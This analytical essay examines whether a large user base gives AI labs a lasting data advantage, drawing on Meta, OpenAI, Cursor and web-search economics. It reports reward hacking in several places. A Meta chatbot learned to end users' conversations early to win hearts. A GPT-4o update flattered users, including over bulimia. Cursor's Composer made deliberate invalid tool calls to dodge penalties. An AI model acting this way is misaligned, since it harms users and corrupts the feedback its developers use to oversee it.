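Large audiences matter more when a signal is rare. Users of Meta AI can put a heart on an answer, and about one message in a thousand gets one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on a million of Meta AI's answers, 100,000 of which had hearts. At that rate, Meta needed about 100 million messages to collect the hearts. A billion users each sending one message a month would send that many in three days, while 100,000 users each sending three messages a day would take 11 months.

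The researchers then used the reward model to train three versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. They gave hearts no weight in one, a moderate weight in another and a high weight in the third, and kept the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
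|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, mostly from role-play, relationship advice and companionship. The answers became more cheerful, but their helpfulness score, which came from a reward model trained on experts' judgements, fell, so the model gained approval without becoming more capable.

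People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers that said goodbye were twice as likely as average to get one. Training therefore favoured goodbyes, and the high-weight model began ending conversations that the user hadn't finished. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model gets a higher score by exploiting a flaw in how the score works.

Meta also retrained its social chatbots repeatedly on live traffic. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) covers 15 generations of models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, all descended from Llama 3.1. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new models increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The share of instructions that the models followed also rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, so they improved at more than winning users' approval. However, each generation combined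 user data with Meta's internal data and changes in method, so the gain from user data alone is unknown.

This work weakens the argument that Llama 4 disappointed because Meta left its user data unused. In the months before the model's release, Meta was learning from live conversations and successfully used them to make characters that people wanted to talk to.

### Why OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

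The flattering version of ChatGPT that praised a user's bulimia was an update to the GPT-4o model. OpenAI began rolling it out on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

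User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who had tried the update liked it, so OpenAI sided with the users and released it. Users' preference for agreeable answers had therefore affected both the training and the test that should have caught the mistake.

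Collecting more ratings would not have fixed this. Suppose a lab estimates the quality of an answer by averaging n ratings. If b is the bias, meaning the amount by which users overrate flattering answers on average, and s is the spread of individual ratings, then

average squared error = b² + s²/n.

More ratings shrink the second term, which is random noise, but leave the first unchanged. Suppose an accurate answer is better than a flattering one, but 52% of users prefer the flattering one. With 100 votes, the accurate answer still wins about 31% of the time by chance. With 10,000 votes it almost never wins, so the larger audience makes the lab more confident in the worse answer.

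Han and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's model, their reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, so more data of the same kind could have corrected little. To reduce the bias, a lab has to measure something else, such as whether the answer was true or whether the user was still happy with it a month later.

A large audience did help OpenAI discover the fault. The company monitored use after the rollout and within two days had no doubt that something was wrong. This supports the idea that wide use exposes problems quickly, although a few expert testers had sensed this one before the rollout.

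### How Cursor learns from accepted code

Whether programmers accept suggested code is a more useful signal than heart reactions, because programmers have to work with the code they accept. Cursor has used this signal to retrain its models several times a day.

Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

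0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%.

Cursor releases a version of its Tab model, records which suggestions programmers accept, adjusts the model to make rewarded behaviour more likely, and releases the new version. The method needs fresh data at every step, because records of an older version don't show how programmers would react to the current one. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

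The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303. Getting about as many useful suggestions with fewer interruptions makes the product better, but the result is mainly evidence that the model had learned when not to make a suggestion, and much weaker evidence that it had become better at writing code.

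Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from live use, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it on coding tests before release. In a comparison on live users, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These improvements are small and were measured in one product. The coding tests only screened out versions that had got worse, and Jackson and colleagues don't report a gain on them.

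Composer also found ways to game the reward. Agents call tools to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any record that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

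Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live use than in simulated tasks, where cheating simply raises the model's score. This is plausible for unfinished programming work, which programmers notice, but less so for flattery, which users may enjoy.

Live retraining is the strongest argument that a large user base helps, because both the amount of data and the speed of collecting it matter. The signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch. A product with a tenth of Cursor's traffic would take ten times as long to fill the same batch, so it could update its model far less often. But Cursor did this with far fewer users than Meta or OpenAI has, so a company doesn't need hundreds of millions of users to retrain a model this way.

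Most of Composer's ability came from sources other than training on what users do. Cursor mainly trains Composer in simulated coding environments and credits the gains in Composer 2.5 to more training, harder simulated tasks and new methods. Although Cursor has an excellent supply of coding records, it built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot, which has a small consumer audience.

### Tests that varied the amount of data

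Most of these experiments compare models trained with user data to models trained without it, which shows whether the data helps. Few vary the number of records or users, which researchers must do to learn whether a larger user base helps.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) trained three copies of a model on mixtures in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the data came from LMArena, then measured how often a judge preferred each copy to Llama 3.1 8B on a set of LMArena questions. The rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. The first 30 percentage points of LMArena data raised the rate by 19.2 points, and the next 40 raised it by only 7.2. The gains did not carry over to MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge. More data from the site made the model better at pleasing the site's judges, as Meta's tuning did for a version of Llama 4.

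*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of programmers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, is more encouraging for the feedback loop. The researchers trained a small code-completion model on what programmers ended up writing. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code just before and just after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it treats whatever code is now between those two pieces as the right answer. Another model trims the answer to a suitable length and filters out mistakes.

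Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The model's share of all the code written also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. The improvement was similar among programmers outside the company, whose work hadn't supplied the training data. Dong and colleagues put little weight on standard coding tests, so the result is for one product task. The main experiment kept the amount of data fixed at 50,000 examples, and the large gains came from improving how the team extracted and filtered them.

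In a separate test, Dong and colleagues varied the number of Python examples from 30,000 to 200,000. The model's suggestions matched the reference code more closely as the number of examples grew, with some dips but no sign of levelling off. They conclude that the feedback loop can give a widely used product a lasting advantage. They measured how data improved the model, but not whether the better model attracted more users.

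Their data also came from few users. Tencent's tool had about 10,000 daily users, who made an average of 273 requests each, or 2.73 million a day. If one request in a hundred yielded a usable example, these users would produce 200,000 examples in about a week. More examples kept helping, but at this scale a lab could get more by waiting another week.

Jin and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of audience size itself. They trained one copy of their model on conversations from 1,268 people and another on about the same amount of data from 10 people. The first copy did better on real users' conversations, probably because its data covered a wider range of tastes and requests. With at most 1,268 people, the experiment doesn't show whether a billion users would improve a model much more than 10 million would, which is the question that matters commercially.

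## How much extra data is worth: economic models and evidence from web search

The closest evidence on how much a very large user base improves a product comes from web search, which is also where Van Hautte got the argument for a data feedback loop. Search engines have learned from billions of clicks for more than two decades. Economists have measured how much additional clicks improve the results and modelled when this kind of learning gives a company a lasting lead.

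### When learning from customers protects a leader

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model a contest between an established company and a newcomer whose products both improve with use. Each product has a basic value s, which has nothing to do with data. It also has an extra value f(N), which rises with the number of periods N in which the company has served customers, until the company has learned all it can. Customers buy whichever product offers more for its price. The newcomer wins if its s + V is at least as high as the established company's, where

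V = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δ f(N + 1) + δ² f(N + 2) + …].

V is a weighted average of what the company's data would be worth in this period and every later one if the company won all the customers from now on. Each period counts δ times as much as the one before it, where δ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the established company has already learned all it can, which adds 10 points to its product. The newcomer has no data but could eventually learn just as much, in equal steps. If that takes 5 periods, its V is 7.4, and it needs a basic product 2.6 points better than its rival's to win. If it takes 50 periods, its V is only 1.8 and its basic product must be 8.2 points better, so the same head start is a much larger obstacle.

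To win, the newcomer may have to sell below cost at first and earn the money back later. That requires patient investors, which AI start-ups have had, and a market where customers pay. If both products are free, customers choose the one that is better today, so the newcomer needs a basic product 10 points better. By this reasoning, data should protect a free chatbot more than a coding agent that charges by the token, because a rival can offer programmers a discount, as Meta did for those who let it train on their work.

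The outlook for newcomers is worse in Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*. In their model, two companies compete by investing in quality, and user data makes each improvement cheaper. Improving a product by x costs

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D),

where D is the company's market share in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to innovate, and α measures how much user data matters. If γ is 1 and α is 0.5, an improvement of 0.4 costs 0.10 for a company with 90% of the market and 0.26 for one with 10%. The larger company can match anything the smaller one does for less money, so the smaller one eventually gives up. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that one company comes to dominate from almost any starting point if the contest lasts long enough. After that, neither company invests much.

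This result depends on quality having no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller note that with a limit, the leader would run out of improvements and the follower could catch up. AI capability has no obvious limit, but the leader's advantage lasts only if user data keeps making further improvements cheaper. If models mainly learn tone and format from users, a lab can reach a point where more user data no longer helps, while capability keeps rising for other reasons.

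AI labs haven't behaved as if one of them had won the market. Despite ChatGPT's huge audience, OpenAI and its rivals have kept increasing their spending, and leads in capability have become shorter. User data may matter too little to decide the contest, or the contest may not be over. The economic model also assumes that companies get data only from their own customers, whereas AI labs can buy it.

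Evans calls personalisation stickiness rather than a network effect, but Hagiu and Wright show that a network effect appears when a product learns both about each user and from all of them, even if the product is free. People who expect to stay with an assistant have a reason to pick the one that others will pick, because its later improvement depends on those other users.

### Diminishing returns, stale data and substitutes

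In machine learning, error often falls as a power of the amount of data. Suppose error is proportional to n^(−0.1), where n is the number of records and the exponent is illustrative, not drawn from any lab's user data. Ten times the data then multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, a cut of about 21%.

| Data compared with a rival's | Error compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 7% lower |
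| 10 times | 21% lower |
| 100 times | 37% lower |
| 1,000 times | 50% lower |

In a close race, even a 7% cut in errors would be worth having. But the percentages apply only to errors that user data can fix. If those make up a fifth of a model's errors, ten times the data removes only about 4% of all its errors.

A fairly small audience can also supply a lot of labels. A lab with 10 million weekly users who each have ten conversations a week and rate 1% of them (again, illustrative numbers) would collect 10 million × 10 × 0.01 = 1 million ratings a week. Every half day, it would get more ratings than the 66,000 answer pairs used to train R1's reward model. A lab with a billion such users would collect 100 million ratings a week and, by the table above, have 37% less of the error that ratings can fix than the smaller lab.

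The smaller lab would need almost two years to collect what the larger one gets in a week, so it matters how long the data stays useful. Suppose a tenth of a lab's records lose their value each month, because newer models no longer make the mistakes recorded in them or people have started asking for other things. The useful stock then levels off at ten months' worth of records. A newcomer that attracts as many users as the leader has 72% of the leader's useful stock after one year and 92% after two. Staleness reduces the advantage of starting first, but a lab with a tenth of the leader's users still levels off at a tenth of the leader's stock. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, data lasts for only one period and the market still tips toward one firm.

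Substitutes are a bigger threat to the leader. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models a publisher that decides how much of its data to share with an AI company, which can buy the rest from experts. In the paper's example, having all the users is worth 1 to either company, and a full set of expert data costs 0.32. If the publisher shares nothing, the AI company buys everything from experts, takes every user and makes a profit of 0.68. The publisher does better by sharing 68% of its data and paying the AI company 0.1 per unit to take it. The AI company then has no reason to buy data from experts, and the publisher keeps 32% of the users.

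The example assumes that experts can replace all of the publisher's data. Where that is true, keeping data exclusive protects its owner only if replacing it costs more than the customers are worth. Labs already pay contractors for coding problems and office work, so replacement seems affordable for many skilled tasks. Data is harder to replace when it covers problems that nobody at the lab knows about until a user runs into them.

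### How much additional searches improve results

Popular queries get better search results than rare ones, partly because they are easier. A search engine needs little user data to find the right page for "facebook.com". *Scale Effects in Web Search*, by He, Kannan and colleagues, analyzed logs of hundreds of billions of searches from two large search engines. Across all queries, the click rate, a common measure of whether results are useful, was about 20 points higher for the queries with the most past clicks. But when the researchers followed about 18,000 fairly new queries as they became more popular, the click rate rose by only about 2 points over the first 1,000 clicks. Most of the apparent benefit of scale probably came from comparing hard queries with easy ones.

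A gain of two percentage points may still matter commercially. He et al. give the example of a newcomer that reaches a click rate of 60% with no past data, while established companies are at 70%. A gain of 2 or 3 points would close 20% to 30% of that gap. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, whose search engine, Bing, had less data than Google's, so they had little reason to play down the value of scale.

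*Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) used Yahoo search logs and found that results for a keyword improved faster when Yahoo had more data on the individuals searching for it. A search engine with longer user histories may therefore become better than one with equally many users but shorter histories. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021), a field experiment in online news, likewise found personal data much more effective than aggregate data, although the returns to personal data diminished quickly.

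Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, ran a cleaner test with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and answered the same 5,000 queries with 12 amounts of click data, from 0.1% to 100% of what it had. People who didn't know which search engine had produced the results then rated a sample of them on a seven-point scale.

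For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, Cliqz's results were still improving when it used all its data, and Google's were clearly better.

The method may exaggerate the effect on rare queries. To simulate having 90% of the data, Cliqz multiplied each count of past clicks by 0.9 and rounded down. A page with 100 clicks kept 90, but a page with a single click dropped to zero. Actually losing a tenth of the data would have erased only about one in ten of those single clicks. Klein and colleagues also give reasons to think their estimates are too low, such as Cliqz not retraining its algorithm on the smaller amounts of data, so it is unclear whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

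In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) find a much smaller benefit for Bing. For a year, they followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing, counting only improvements that came from changes in the top result. Each doubling of the number of searches added roughly half a percentage point to the click rate. They estimate that Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work speculative because it assumes the pattern for new search terms also holds for older and more popular ones.

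The click studies agree fairly well on the gain from more searches for a single query. When the number of searches grows from 300 to 1,900, He and colleagues' results show a gain of about 2 points, while Allcott and colleagues estimate 1.5. When it grows from 1 to 5,000, Schäfer and Sapi's results show a gain of 3 to 5 points, while Allcott and colleagues estimate 6.1.

### Why the studies disagree about rare queries

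"Rare" means different things in these studies. In the Cliqz data, a rare query came up about once a week, though the same query could come up hundreds of times a week on Google. Allcott and colleagues count 38.7% of Bing's searches as rare, meaning that people entered the query fewer than 100 times in a year.

The size of the search engine probably explains much of the disagreement. If quality rises by a fixed amount each time data doubles, the quality gap between two companies depends on how many doublings separate them. Google has about eight times Bing's share of US desktop searches, or about three doublings. If Google had 1,000 times as much data as Cliqz, the difference would be about ten doublings. A lack of data could then be a serious obstacle for a tiny search engine but a minor one for a company as large as Bing. By the same measure, an AI lab with 10 million users is between six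 and seven doublings behind one with a billion.

Many rare queries also mean the same thing as other queries. When He and colleagues grouped 1.1 billion rare queries by the pages that people clicked, they found about a tenth as many distinct intentions. A search engine can therefore use what it learned from a common query to answer an unusual one with the same meaning. More data makes such links easier to find, which is a further benefit of scale, but the links also let a company learn about a query it has rarely seen.

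### Better results brought few new users

The feedback loop also requires that better results attract users, and in search that link looks weak. Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment with 2,354 desktop users in the United States, most of whom used Google. They paid some of them to use Bing for two weeks and secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for a random subset. People noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share in that group fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop could have been chance, though the true effect could also have been as large as 9 points.

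Experience with Bing had a clearer effect than extra data. Among Google users offered $10 to switch, 58% accepted, and a third of those chose to stay with Bing when the payments ended. Only 1.2% of Google users switched when they were asked to choose a search engine without being paid. In a simulation that gave Bing all of Google's click data, Google's market share stayed at 88.9%.

Search may be a poor guide to how strongly AI users respond to quality. Programmers seem to switch quickly when a better coding model appears, and Claude's phone app grew mostly after its models had improved. If AI users respond more strongly to quality than search users do, even a small improvement from extra data could attract many more of them.

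### The Google antitrust case

In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that this volume improved its results, particularly for rare queries. In one sample of 3.7 million distinct queries on Google and Bing, 93% appeared only on Google. Mehta also found that generative AI had not yet removed the need for user data in search. But internal Google tests, which Allcott and colleagues cite from the ruling, suggested that the company could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

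In his September 2025 ruling on remedies, Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. Nobody at the first trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but they were central to the remedies hearing. He judged that AI companies were better placed, financially and technologically, to compete with Google than almost any traditional search company had been in decades. Partly because of this new competition, he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He barred exclusive distribution deals, including for the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some of its search index and click data with qualified competitors.

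The remedies ruling also contains evidence that better methods can replace data. Google trained a newer ranking model, RankEmbed, on a hundredth of the data used for its earlier ones. RankEmbed gave better results and helped especially with rare queries, where scale is supposed to matter most. Mehta still ordered Google to share the click data used to build RankEmbed, so he evidently thought rivals would benefit.

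Economists differ on how much a data-sharing order will achieve. Allcott and colleagues expect little from data sharing, while Klein and colleagues consider it necessary for competition but probably not sufficient. Hagiu and Wright point out that a newcomer that expects to receive the leader's data has less reason to compete for customers now. Neither ruling had to decide how much chatbot conversations improve a general model.

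### How far the comparison with search carries over

A search engine can use clicks almost directly as answers, because many people enter the same query and it can show the next person the page that earlier people chose. A general model often has to solve new tasks, and the record of one programmer's bug seldom contains the fix for another's. Training therefore has to generalize from such records, and a lab may be able to teach the model the same thing with public text or invented problems.

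Search engines also rely on people to judge whether a page was what they wanted, whereas an AI model can practise a maths problem thousands of times while a program checks the answers. Search is therefore probably close to a best case for the value of user data, at least compared with skills that a computer can check. AI models are more like search engines when they give advice, write or do other work without a clear right answer.

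In both search and AI, rivals can borrow what a leader has learned. Cliqz built its click data partly from people who used its browser or add-on while searching on Google. Klein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a smaller Chinese search engine lost access to the market leader's search suggestions, and clicks on its own suggestions fell by 4.6%. An AI lab that trains on a rival's answers can borrow much more, because each answer may contain a complete solution.

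The comparison most favours large labs when agents do long and unusual jobs. These resemble rare queries, because each kind of job comes up so rarely that a small lab may never see it. Suppose one kind of job occurs once in 10 million sessions. A lab with 100 million sessions a month sees about ten examples in a month, while a lab with 1 million has less than a 10% chance of seeing one. If thousands of such kinds of job together make up much of what agents do, the larger lab sees nearly all of them every month and the smaller lab sees about a tenth. Hired experts can't fully close this gap, because a lab can only commission problems that somebody has thought of.

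This is a good argument for expecting user data to matter more as agents take on longer work, but the jobs may be less different than it implies. Moving an old hospital database to new software is unusual, but most of the steps, such as reading an error message or checking that no records are missing, occur in many other jobs. A lab can practise those steps separately, much as a search engine can learn about a rare query from common ones. And if a lab has ten records of an agent failing six hours into a rare job, it can see where its model is weak, but it still has to find a solution and a way to check it.

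If the argument is right, labs with the most agent sessions should be furthest ahead on long, unusual tasks and only slightly ahead on short, familiar ones. Grok 4.6 is weak evidence against this, because it was far behind Claude on very long coding tasks despite being trained on Cursor's records. But Anthropic also has many agent sessions, and neither company publishes how many it can train on or how long they last.
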